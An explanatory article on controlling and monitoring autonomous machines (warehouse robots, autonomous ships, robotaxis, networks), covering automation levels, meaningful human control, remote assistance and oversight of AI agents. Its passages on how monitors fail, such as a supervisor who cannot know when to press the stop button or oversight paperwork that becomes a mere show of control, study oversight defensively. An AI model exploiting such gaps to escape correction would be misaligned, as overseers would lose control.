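# Control and monitoring of autonomous systems in warehouses, shipping, cars and networks

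## The systems and the parties behind them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions within a task people have set, without a person approving each action. Such systems carry goods around warehouses, steer ships, drive taxis and route internet traffic. Controlling one means, roughly, being able to direct or stop it. Monitoring one means watching it for dangerous behaviour, with some way to raise an alarm or step in. People, companies, other machines and public authorities divide these jobs differently in each industry.

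### Four kinds of system

Warehouse robots mostly carry things. A low wheeled robot brings a shelving unit to an employee, who picks out the items for a customer's order, and robotic arms later sort the packages. Amazon entered the field in 2012 by buying the robot maker Kiva Systems. One of its carriers, Hercules, reads a grid of markers on the floor to find its position and works out its own movements, but it takes overall direction from a fleet manager, the central program that assigns tasks and routes to many robots. Hercules works in areas that only authorised specialists may enter, while a newer model, Proteus, moves among employees. In mid-2025 Amazon announced that it had deployed its one-millionth robot and had robots at more than 300 sites. The robot count is the company's own and covers robots deployed, which may be more than the number at work on a given day.

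On a ship, software can take over navigation (keeping a course and avoiding other vessels) and engine supervision. In engine supervision, the more familiar of the two, sensors track temperatures and pressures, and software adjusts the machinery or calls an engineer. In *New international framework will regulate ships*, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, calls a ship autonomous if developers have designed and verified its technology to control actions without human intervention. Few ships qualify, though counts vary considerably by source. *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation*, an article on the Japanese site Nippon.com, counts four that had approval for commercial operation by March 2026: two container ships, a passenger ferry and a cargo ship that vehicles can drive onto. They may sail without a human pilot under certain conditions,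 and staff ashore follow them by satellite. The article also claims that nobody else supports several autonomous commercial ships from land at once. That claim is hard to reconcile with a Norwegian trial that Workboat365 describes in *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. In the trial, which began in February 2026, one technician ashore oversees three vessels with crews still on their bridges.

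A driverless car does all the steering, braking and accelerating itself, and watches the road to do so. The hardware and software that do this without a human driver, within set conditions, are called the automated driving system. Its best-known use is the robotaxi, and the largest American fleet belongs to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) put that fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, relying on a news report with unnamed sources. The number looks about right, since Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) used regulatory data, which give a firmer measure of use, to report 1,528,823 driverless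 rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day.

A network is the least visible of the four systems, because only data moves in it. Routers, the machines that pass traffic from one line to the next, work out paths among themselves and find new ones when a cable fails. Engineers describe the configuration they want, and software applies it to many machines at once. Repair is also partly automatic. For example, a program may detect that a server has stopped responding, take it out of service and restart it. Engineers call the part of the network that makes these decisions the control plane, to distinguish it from the part that carries the traffic. (They also use "autonomous system" in an older, separate sense, for any network under a single administration.) The reach of a network can be judged by what depends on it. Amazon's cloud business stores and processes the sensor and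 camera data from the company's warehouse robots. That robot operation, which spanned more than 300 sites in 2025, is only one of the cloud network's customers.

### Which cars need a driver

The word "self-driving" covers both cars that a person must watch constantly and cars with nobody in the front seat. The usual way to tell them apart is the scale in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. The scale has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation).

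At Levels 0 to 2 a person is driving. A Level 2 feature may handle both steering and speed, but the person must supervise it constantly. According to SAE's chart, as printed in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), this holds "even if your feet are off the pedals". According to *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, you are still driving if the design expects you to pay attention.

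From Level 3 upwards, the automated driving system does the driving. At Level 3, the person may stop driving but, for safety, must take over when prompted. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a feature that drives in slow, dense motorway traffic and alerts the driver to resume when the traffic clears. A Level 4 system does not rely on a person to take over for safety. It works only within its operational design domain, the places and conditions its developer designed it for, and when it cannot continue it brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", typically a stop. A person may still have to drive the car to places outside that domain. A robotaxi that carries passengers without a driver, but only in certain cities, fits Level 4. Level 5 removes the limits on where the car can go.

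The standard's levels describe whichever feature is engaged at the moment, so one car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in town. They also describe the role that the design assigns to a person, even if that person neglects it, so a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. The levels do not cover automatic emergency braking, because it acts only for a moment and does not change who is driving.

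Shipping has borrowed the vocabulary of levels, and the Nippon.com article rates the four Japanese ships as equivalent to Level 4. The IMO's new code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code, took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary code for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026). It applies to single functions as well as to whole ships. A vessel might steer itself in open water but still need people for docking, so one overall level would describe it poorly.

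### The chain of parties

All four kinds of system involve much the same parties. The developer writes the software that makes the decisions, and the manufacturer builds the machine that carries them out. Suppliers provide components, computing and the wireless or satellite link. The operator is the organisation that runs the system in service, and some of its staff watch the machines or help them when they get stuck. People near the machines are also involved, though they may not have agreed to be. A regulator sets conditions for the system's use and can withdraw permission.

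| Party | Warehouse | Ship | Robotaxi | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Robotics company, or the operator itself | Maker of the navigation system | Driving-software company | Equipment vendor, or the operator's engineers |
| Manufacturer | Robot factory | Shipyard and engine maker | Carmaker | Maker of routers and servers |
| Suppliers | Cloud computing, on-site wireless | Satellite link, radar, charts | Mobile network, sensors | Software components, cables, electricity |
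| Operator | Retailer or logistics firm | Shipping company | Robotaxi company | Cloud or telecoms company |
| Staff who watch or assist | Floor specialists, maintenance crews | Crew aboard, staff of the remote operations centre | Remote assistants, roadside crews | On-call engineers |
| People nearby | Pickers and packers | Passengers, crews of other vessels | Riders, pedestrians, road workers | Customers and their own users |
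| Regulator | Workplace safety authority | Flag state | State and federal vehicle authorities | Telecoms and cybersecurity authorities |

One company can hold several roles. Amazon designs, builds and operates its warehouse robots, so there are fairly few parties to ask about a faulty one. By contrast, Meguri 2040, the project behind the Japanese ships, is a consortium of more than 50 companies and organisations.

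Shipping also involves the flag state, the country where an owner registers a ship, which has no close match elsewhere. The flag state must approve the ship, and it often authorises a classification society, a private body of technical experts, to check it. Kasimatis, in *What IMO’s MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, explains that the code widens these checks. Safety now depends on the ship, the remote operations centre (usually ashore, where people supervise or control the ship), the digital link between the two, and the people at both ends. The centre therefore needs certification along with the ship. Kasimatis writes for DNV, a classification society that sells this kind of assurance, but the reasoning holds without the commercial interest, because a bad link makes the system unsound even if the ship is sound.

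"People nearby" is the broadest entry in the table, and the effects on them are easy to underrate because those less obvious than collisions can be more numerous. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) describes research by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, who compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its conventional ones, partly using records from 2016 to 2019. The robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. The researchers found signs that faster work contributed to the rise in strains and repetitive-motion problems. The comparison cannot link an injury to a particular robot, and the records predate much of today's fleet, but it suggests that machines can harm people nearby without touching them, by setting the pace of work.

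### One robotaxi trip

If a rider in San Francisco orders a Waymo car in late November 2026, state regulators have already decided that the car may carry customers and that it must stay off freeways. Robotaxis need permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and its Public Utilities Commission to test or carry customers in the state. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone and another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reported that the company then stopped freeway rides in every market where it had offered them.

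At least two companies produce the car that arrives. A carmaker, Zeekr in the case of Waymo's newer vans, builds the vehicle. Waymo, as developer, adds the computers and sensors. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways* (2025) lists five lidars (which measure distance with laser light), six radars and 29 cameras on the fifth-generation system. Waymo is also the operator, so it decides which car to send, keeps the fleet charged and clean, and answers the rider's complaints.

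Waymo's automated driving system needs no human help for most of a trip. If the traffic lights at a junction have failed, the software treats the junction as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but it occasionally sends a request for confirmation to the company's "fleet response" staff. The request travels over a mobile network, so the network's supplier also plays a part in the trip. A person looks at the situation and replies, and the car drives on. This is remote assistance, in which the person advises and the car still does the driving. In remote driving, a person steers or brakes from a distance. Assembly magazine noted that SAE's 2021 revision defined the two separately.

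The exchange normally goes unnoticed. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation run by an electricity company outside the chain cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco, the Cyprus Mail reported. Waymo's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, by the company's account, but so many requested confirmation at once that the replies came late. Cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights flashing, and Waymo suspended the service until the next day. The company said it had devised the confirmation procedure in its early days and was now adapting it to a larger fleet. It also began updating the software so that cars would have information about power cuts and proceed more decisively.

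People nearby also help, mostly by coping with the car's behavior. Other drivers wait behind it when it hesitates, and a police officer may have to wave it through. After the rider gets out, the car drives off empty. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, which leaves nobody on board to notice that something has gone wrong.

### The loop and the monitor beside it

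At the junction, the car went through one cycle of a loop that every autonomous system runs. The system senses its surroundings or its own condition, uses those readings to decide what to do next, and then acts. The action changes what the system senses in the next cycle. A car repeats this loop many times a second.

A Hercules warehouse robot's cameras detect floor markers, people and other robots. Its software chooses a movement that fits the job from the fleet manager, and its motors turn the wheels. In a network, the software reads traffic levels and error counts, then changes a route or a setting. Ship Universe's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Made Simple* (2026) describes ships on which radar, cameras and the radio signals by which ships identify themselves feed software that predicts the risk of collision and then "proposes or executes" a manoeuvre. If an officer must approve each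 proposal, the ship is not acting as an autonomous system in the sense defined above. If the software executes the manoeuvre itself, the officer only supervises.

A monitor is a person or device that watches a system for dangerous behaviour and can raise an alarm or intervene. It needs information about the system, which may come from the same sensor readings the system uses, a record of its decisions, or just a view of the machine from outside. It also needs a means of raising the alarm or intervening, such as a siren, a telephone or a brake. An intervention changes or stops what the system is doing while it is doing it. For example, a shore technician intervenes by altering a ship's course in mid-voyage. Waymo's recall in June was not an intervention in this sense, because it came after the cars had driven into the construction zones and could only affect later trips.

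By this definition, the remote assistant at the dark junction was briefly part of the deciding step rather than a monitor, because the car sent a request for a judgement and the assistant supplied it. The same person would have been monitoring if they had been watching the camera feed for trouble without being prompted. One employee may well do both jobs in a shift, but the jobs protect against different failures. Someone who only answers requests learns about situations the software flagged as uncertain, but not about dangers it failed to detect.

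When a system cannot continue, either because a monitor has stopped it or because its own software cannot handle the situation, it should fall back to a safe state. For driverless cars, this is the minimal risk condition already mentioned. A warehouse robot can usually halt where it is. A ship in a current keeps moving after its engine stops, so its safe state takes more planning. A network may return to the last configuration that worked. How safe the state is also depends on the people nearby. The Waymo cars that stopped in the December blackout had their lights flashing, but they held up traffic while a third of the city's power was out.

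## What it means to control a machine that acts by itself

Several parties share control of a Waymo car in California. State regulators decide which roads it may use, the rider chooses the destination, and Waymo's engineers can rewrite its software, but no person is operating the brake. It is easier to say who controls the car if we split control into four powers: to set the task and its limits, to command an immediate action, to stop the system, and to change its software.

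### Four powers

Before an autonomous system acts, people set its task and limits, for example by closing part of a warehouse to robots. While it is running, they can give it commands that take effect at once, such as a shore technician's order to turn a ship. Stopping the system is cruder, because the person need not know what it should do instead, but this works only if there is a safe state to fall back to. Changing the software affects how the system responds in every later situation, including ones its programmers did not consider.

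The table gives the usual holders of each power, though a contract or a permit can move any of them.

| Power | Robotaxi | Remotely supervised ship | Warehouse fleet | Cloud network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the task and its limits | Rider picks the destination; operator sets the service area; regulators set permit conditions | Shipping company and master plan the voyage; flag state approves the ship's use | Operator, through rules in the fleet manager | Operator's engineers; customers, for the services they rent |
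| Command an action now | The car's own software; a remote driver, if the company uses one | Officer aboard, or staff ashore while the link works | Fleet manager; specialists, by hand | Control plane; on-call engineers, by hand |
| Stop the system | Operator; rider, by asking the car to pull over | Crew aboard, or staff ashore while the link works | Floor staff, for one robot or area; operator, for the fleet | On-call engineers, who can halt a change more easily than the whole network |
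| Change its software | Developer | Maker of the navigation system, subject to the flag state's checks | Robotics company, or an operator that builds its own robots | Equipment vendor; operator's engineers |

In every column except the ship's, a program gives most of the immediate commands. Regulators mostly set limits. California's DMV used a permit condition to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, but it cannot use one to brake a particular car. A party can also have authority it cannot exercise, as when the satellite link fails and staff ashore can no longer steer a ship they are still in charge of.

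### Ownership, influence and responsibility

Legal ownership is a fairly poor guide to who directs a machine. A leasing company can own a ship that it never directs, and a thief directs the car he has stolen.

Influence is harder to separate from control, which here means being able to direct or stop the system for one's own reasons, with some assurance that it will comply. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb makes a robotaxi brake, and someone who knows this can stop the car at will. This is still influence rather than control, because the pedestrian relies on a response that the developer built in and could change, and has no say in where the car goes next.

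Responsibility concerns who must answer for what happened, and someone can remain responsible after losing control. A drunk driver may be unable to steer at the moment of a crash, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink before driving. The amount of control the law requires also varies. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay for harm it caused without being at fault, whereas a criminal conviction usually requires knowledge and intention. Lawmakers can therefore make a party responsible by passing a statute, but they cannot give it control that way.

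### Meaningful human control

The best-known account of the control people need in order to be responsible for what a machine does grew out of a debate about weapons. In the 2010s the campaign group Article 36 and others argued that people must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The phrase won wide support, perhaps partly because nobody had said exactly what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed a definition that also covers civilian machines.

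Some argue that a person's presence is not enough to control a machine. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is involved in the process but has no real say in it. Someone else may make real decisions but badly misunderstand what the machine can do.

Their definition adapts a theory of free will published in 1998 by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who wanted to explain how people can be responsible for their actions even if prior causes fully account for them. They argue that a responsible person has "guidance control", meaning that the action comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. If an agoraphobic man sees someone outside who needs help but cannot bring himself to leave the house, his process fails to respond to a good reason. A brainwashed woman may respond well to reasons, but the process is not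 her own. To own a process, people must see that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for it. Someone who tosses a coin to settle an important matter has accepted that method and cannot blame the coin for the result.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the theory to people and machines together. If a driverless car is part of the process by which people get things done, one can ask whether the whole process responds to reasons and whether it belongs to anybody.

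The **tracking condition** covers the response to reasons. The system, including the people in it, must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. "Respond" has a precise meaning here, which the philosophers take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. It concerns what would happen if things were different. For a driverless car, it would require at least the following:

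- If a pedestrian were in the road, the car would register one.
- If no pedestrian were in the road, the car would not register one.
- If the relevant human reasons changed, for example because a town wanted slower traffic near a new school, the car's behaviour would change too.

A good record does not prove that a system meets this condition. One image classifier sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly, but only by detecting snow, which happened to appear behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The condition doesn't require perfect reliability, so people have to decide how reliable a response must be for a given purpose.

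The **tracing condition** requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The condition fails if the programmers know a machine's limits but think its use is somebody else's problem, while the users accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. The result may be a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be held to account for a harm.

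The definition allows the relevant reasons to be those of a legislator or designer rather than of the person at the controls. It also allows a system under meaningful human control to do wrong. For example, an officer who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians controls it in this sense, which is part of why the officer is to blame.

### The definition applied to cars

In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) worked out what tracking means for cars that a person and software take turns driving. They started from the traffic psychologist John Michon's model, which divides driving into strategic planning (where to go), tactical manoeuvring (whether to overtake) and operational control (steering and braking). On a loose reading of this model, a person controls a car if it goes to the chosen destination. They thought this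 standard was too weak, because the person might have little idea how the car gets there.

They instead arranged reasons on a scale by how closely they bear on the machine's behaviour. The intention to steer right now is "proximal". The plan to get home safely is more "distal", and a society's traffic laws are even more distal. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, sets out a similar range. Its example of a tactical reason is a driver's wish for a smooth lane change, which the car satisfies only if the driver would consider the change smooth.

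The scale gives an unusual reading of a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road. Autopilot was a Level 2 feature, so the driver was supposed to be watching. The car tracked his proximal reasons well, since it would have slowed if he had pressed the brake in time. But he also intended to arrive alive, and the car could not act on that. It did not recognise the lorry, and it had no way of detecting that he was unable to intervene and then stopping itself. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more control. This seems right, provided the added automation serves the person's plans and does not just replace their steering.

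They also sketch a policy for resolving conflicts between reasons:

1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that remain, respond to the most proximal.

In one of their invented cases, Lucy drives by hand through fog, and her car overrides her steering to avoid a wreck she hasn't seen, which serves her own plan. In another, John sees the wreck and wants to drive on, but his car pulls over and disables the pedals because he has a legal duty to help the victims. The same rule produces both results, so one could say that John's car is under meaningful human control even though John himself has lost control of it. The philosophers accept that people will disagree about which reasons should take priority.

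### Criticisms of the account

John's case points to a weakness in the definition, which requires a system to track the *relevant* reasons of the *relevant* people but does not say which those are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that people who accept the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a particular system meets it. A company could exploit this by counting only the reasons its product already serves.

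Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that a system must track normative reasons, the considerations that actually count for or against an action, whether or not anyone is moved by them. People's motives can be bad reasons. An angry driver may want to tailgate, and a car that tailgates in response is not under control in any sense worth protecting. But on some moral theories, including many versions of consequentialism, normative reasons are the same for everyone. If preventing an injury is equally a reason for the driver, the carmaker and a passer-by, then a car's response to it does not show whose reason the car is tracking. Tracking would then not help to decide who is responsible, which was much of its purpose.

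*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible answer by tying a person's reasons for acting to their role. A supervisor has a duty to her own students because she is their supervisor, even if education matters to everyone. Similarly, a robotaxi company has duties to its riders that a passer-by lacks. The answer works where roles are clear, and its proponents limit it to such cases. It is less helpful for a ship whose owner, master, software maker and shore staff all have some duty to keep it safe.

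*Meaningful human control* (2021) noted that nobody had yet described the general system properties that would put tracking and tracing into practice. Both conditions are also hard to measure, because they concern what people understand and what a machine would do in other circumstances. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines questionnaires with measures of drivers' behaviour in partially automated cars, which is sensible because drivers can wrongly feel that they are in control.

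The tracing condition may also be too demanding for large systems. No single engineer understands all of a cloud network or a modern driving system. Few such systems would meet the condition if "understanding" means knowing every part, while nearly all would if it means having only a general idea of the risks. A useful standard would probably fall between these and require knowing the situations in which the system is likely to fail, but the definition does not specify this.

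### The argument from machine speed

Some people doubt that anyone can control a machine that outpaces them. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, gave an early version of this argument. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, pointed out that human criticism of a fast machine may arrive long after it could do any good. He said only that our slowness *may* nullify our control. The stronger argument goes like this:

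1. The system acts faster than any person can notice a problem and intervene.
2. A person controls an action only if they could intervene before it takes effect.
3. Therefore, nobody controls what the system does.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the question is whether they are true.

The first premise depends on the situation. Let *w* be the time between the first visible sign of danger and the harm, and *r* the time a person needs to notice, decide and act plus the time the machine needs to respond. Intervention can succeed only if *r* is less than *w*. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, so if a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, *w* is about 1.4 seconds. A person who needs 1.5 seconds just to reach the brake is too late. Two ships two nautical miles apart, closing at a combined 20 knots, would meet in six minutes. If an officer needs one minute to decide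 and the ship needs two to turn clear, there are three minutes to spare. The officer has this time because the danger develops slowly, even though the ship's software may run through its loop as often as the car's.

Designers can also make a system wait for a person. Waymo's cars did this in the December blackout and blocked traffic. Waiting can make other systems less useful too. AI agents carry out long series of actions on a user's behalf, and Baum and colleagues observe that checking every action would defeat the purpose of delegating.

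Operators can also intervene too late because they don't realize they need to, even when the machine is slow enough to stop in time. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner can stop the machines on any day but goes bankrupt because he learns six months late that he should have stopped production.

The second premise is weaker. It reduces control to commanding and stopping, which are only two of the four powers. Nobody can intervene between a collision and the firing of an airbag, but the engineers who chose the threshold control whether it fires in a minor bump. A long delay does not necessarily end control either. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mention a vehicle on Mars that responds to steering from Earth about 14 minutes late. It can still do what its driver wants if the ground ahead stays the same.

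Weapons researchers have had a version of this dispute. Peter Asaro and others hold that a person must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Mark Roorda replied that commanders keep control if they follow proper targeting procedures before they send the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can control things from a distance and in advance, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a commander may not be able to grasp how a complicated weapon will behave. An airbag is easy to control in advance because its designers can list nearly everything that should set it off, whereas nobody can list nearly every situation a self-driving car must respond to in city traffic.

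### Can limits set beforehand be enough?

Those who reject the argument from speed therefore need to show that people can set useful limits for a machine without being able to list the situations it will face. For weapons, *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that commanders draw up directives before deployment. Baum and colleagues develop this idea more fully for AI agents. They build on Thomas Sheridan's account, in which a supervisor of automation plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors, intervenes and learns from the result. The more a machine does by itself, the harder it is to monitor and intervene, so more of the supervisor's work has to happen before and after the action.

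In one scheme, the person in charge writes an "agenda" for the agent. It sets out the purposes of the task, what the agent may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules don't cover a situation, and when it must hand a decision back. The person later inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. Robotaxis already work under a similar arrangement. A robotaxi's operational design domain defines where and when it may drive, and the robotaxi hands back a decision when it asks a remote assistant for help.

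One objection is that people can write limits only for situations they foresee, and Baum and colleagues largely accept it. Their example is a software secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal is reasonable, because the slot is taken or the request came late. Over a week, though, most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group would have forbidden this pattern if she had thought of it. A longer list of rules would not have solved the problem in general, because a new fact can always make a good rule bad.

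The reply is strong against limits that require the machine to recognise a situation. A rule to stay out of construction zones does nothing if the car fails to identify the zone, and a rule to ask for help when uncertain does nothing if the software is confidently wrong. The reply is much weaker against limits on what the machine can physically do. Halving a warehouse robot's top speed cuts its maximum energy in a collision to a quarter, whatever it hits and whether or not anyone foresaw the collision. A fence keeps a robot away from people it cannot detect. Such limits cap the harm even if the machine behaves badly in a new situation. They also have a downside, since a slower robot moves fewer goods.

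Inspection and revision help prevent a problem from recurring, but they don't protect the first person it harms. The paperwork could also become a show of control while the system runs as before. Baum and colleagues say that their scheme makes this pretence easier to spot but cannot rule it out. Their account covers only cases where one person, rather than an institution, is in charge of one or more agents, so it would need more work before it could apply to a robotaxi company.

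The argument from speed therefore shows only that some actions happen too fast for anyone to command or stop. People can still limit what the machine can do, and how useful this is depends on how well the limits hold when something unexpected happens.

### Two test cases

Ana owns a Level 2 car that keeps a two-second gap behind the vehicle ahead. One night its maker installs software that shortens the gap to 1.4 seconds and removes the longer setting. The next day, at 108 km/h (30 metres a second), the vehicle ahead brakes hard and Ana's car fails to react. Ana takes 1.5 seconds to start braking, and in that time her car travels 45 metres. If both vehicles brake equally hard, the old gap of 60 metres would have left 15 metres to spare, but the new gap of 42 metres is three metres too short.

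Ana still owns the car, chooses the destination and has a working brake pedal. The maker used only its power to change the software, but this made her power to stop the car useless in this situation. By Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition, the car might still pass the tracking condition, because it responds to the reasons of somebody at the company. It does worse on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's version, because it no longer serves Ana's plan to get home safely. The problem is clearest under the tracing condition. If the engineers know about the shorter gap but leave safety to the driver, and Ana accepts that job without knowing what has changed, nobody both understands the change and accepts responsibility for its safety. A clear notice and a chance to refuse the update would partly fix this. The same update would cause less of this problem in a robotaxi, because the company that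 changes the software is also responsible for the driving.

Ben supervises a fleet of warehouse robots from an office. He has a button that stops every robot at once, but his screen shows only how many orders the fleet has completed. A robot with a faulty sensor is heading for an employee, and Ben can't tell from his screen that he needs to press the button.

Ben has a working button that stops the system, but no reason to press it at one moment rather than another. If he halted the fleet for one random minute in an eight-hour shift, the chance of covering the minute that mattered would be 1 in 480. Wiener compared this predicament to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but send back no sense of position, so the patient cannot stand. He wrote that with a fast machine "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off", but Ben's case shows that the same problem can arise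 when the machine is not fast.

The fleet fails the tracking condition here, because the employee's presence makes no difference to what either Ben or the robot does. Ben does not meet the tracing condition either. He may know that people will blame him, but he cannot know what the robots are doing. Whoever designed the office might meet it, having known that the screen left out the robots' surroundings, and much of the responsibility would then move from Ben to that person. The article on human oversight of high-risk AI systems in the European Union's AI Act calls for a stop button "or a similar procedure", but also for overseers to be able to monitor the system and detect anomalies. A camera feed might let Ben see the robot in time, if he happened to be watching the right part of the feed.

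## Advising and driving cars from a distance

Ben, the warehouse supervisor, had a stop button but no way of knowing when to press it. At most robotaxi companies, the car's software sends remote staff a question when it needs help, so they aren't expected to spot the right moment themselves. Once a person answers, the car drives on. This gives the person less to watch than Ben had, but adds the risk that the car may act on a wrong answer.

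SAE International's standard separates remote assistance, in which a person only gives the car information or advice, from remote driving, in which the person does some or all of the driving in real time. SAE calls this real-time driving the "dynamic driving task", and it includes recognising what is on the road as well as operating the controls.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how they use remote staff, and their replies contain much of what the public knows about the job. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the assistants at Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers. Aircraft dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish, whereas a Waymo assistant deals with a car only after the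 car sends a request.

### From question to answer

In its reply to Markey, the robotaxi developer Motional described a typical request, made when a car reaches a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls. Other companies gave more detail in their replies.

1. The software recognises that the situation is ambiguous, and the car stops or slows down. Waymo's cars also send some requests when the software could confidently proceed.
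2. The car sends information about the scene, along with a question or a proposed plan. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, the assistant can also see what the car intends to do.
3. A person answers. At Waymo this is whichever assistant is free and certified for that type of request, which may be as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean.
4. The person approves the plan or suggests another. At Motional, an assistant might suggest two lane changes to get around a blocked area.
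5. The software compares the answer with what the sensors detect at that moment, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
6. If the exchange doesn't solve the problem, the car stays in its minimal risk condition, and the company may send someone to it.

In Waymo's example of the check in step 5, an assistant suggested a path, but the software detected a cyclist about to enter it, so the car waited until the road was clear. In its reply, Waymo said that requests are answered in "a matter of seconds" on average and claimed that the software resolves the vast majority of them before an answer arrives. The car remains responsible for avoiding collisions during the wait.

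The reasons cars need remote help change as the software improves. About 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% by March 2026. These percentages don't show whether the total number of requests fell.

### The replies to Markey

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the seven companies using their letters and follow-up correspondence. The table combines the report's findings with details from the letters. One-way latency is the time data takes to travel from the car to the person, or back. It excludes the person's thinking time.

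| Company | Remote driving | Where remote staff work | Driving licence | One-way latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | US | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms |
| Motional | No | Nevada | US, except for a few staff with disabilities | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | No | United States | US | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph | Texas, California | US, held for at least three years | Not given |
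| Waymo | No, but it has a tool for moving a stopped car at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Local to the place of work | Median 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | No | United States | US | Worst case 333 ms |

Tesla is the only company that allows remote driving in service. Its letter describes this as a last resort. A remote driver can take over only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then caps the speed at 10 mph. Staff can also "nudge" the car a short way forwards or backwards without taking over.

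Waymo's tool is harder to classify. If a car has stopped in a fast lane, a specially trained employee in the United States could prompt it to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. The employee would then decide when the car moves and roughly where, which is close to remote driving even if the software turns the wheels. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

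Waymo is also the only one of the seven with remote assistants abroad. About half of them work in the Philippines, and they need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. Waymo trains them on local road rules and reserves its most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, for staff in the United States. Markey, a Democrat, and Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, both objected. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Carter asked the Transportation Department to investigate, citing road safety and national security.

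Markey's staff argued that distance causes delay. Waymo replied that the route data takes through the network matters much more, noting that its American centres are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. Both have a point. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so even a direct cable from San Francisco to Manila, roughly 11,000 kilometres, would add 55 milliseconds. This is a little over half of the extra 100 milliseconds that Waymo reports for its overseas centres. The rest presumably comes from the network. Whether the extra 100 milliseconds affects the job is more important than what causes it.

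### What a delay costs

A car at 35 mph travels about 15.6 metres a second. The distance it covers before a message arrives is its speed multiplied by the delay. The middle column gives this distance for Tesla's maximum speed under remote driving.

| One-way delay | Distance at 35 mph | Distance at 10 mph | Distance if stationary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | 2.3 m | 0.7 m | 0 |
| 250 ms | 3.9 m | 1.1 m | 0 |
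| 500 ms | 7.8 m | 2.2 m | 0 |

A remote driver sees the road late, and the driver's commands then take time to reach the car. Suppose the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and the delay is 250 milliseconds each way. At 35 mph, the car would travel about 31 metres before it began to brake, compared with about 23 metres if the same driver were in the car. The delay also makes steering harder, because the remote driver is correcting for a position the car has already left.

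Markey's staff cited research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. They did not specify whether this meant one-way or round-trip latency. Waymo's American link would reach 300 milliseconds only if latency is measured as a round trip. The staff also acknowledged that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

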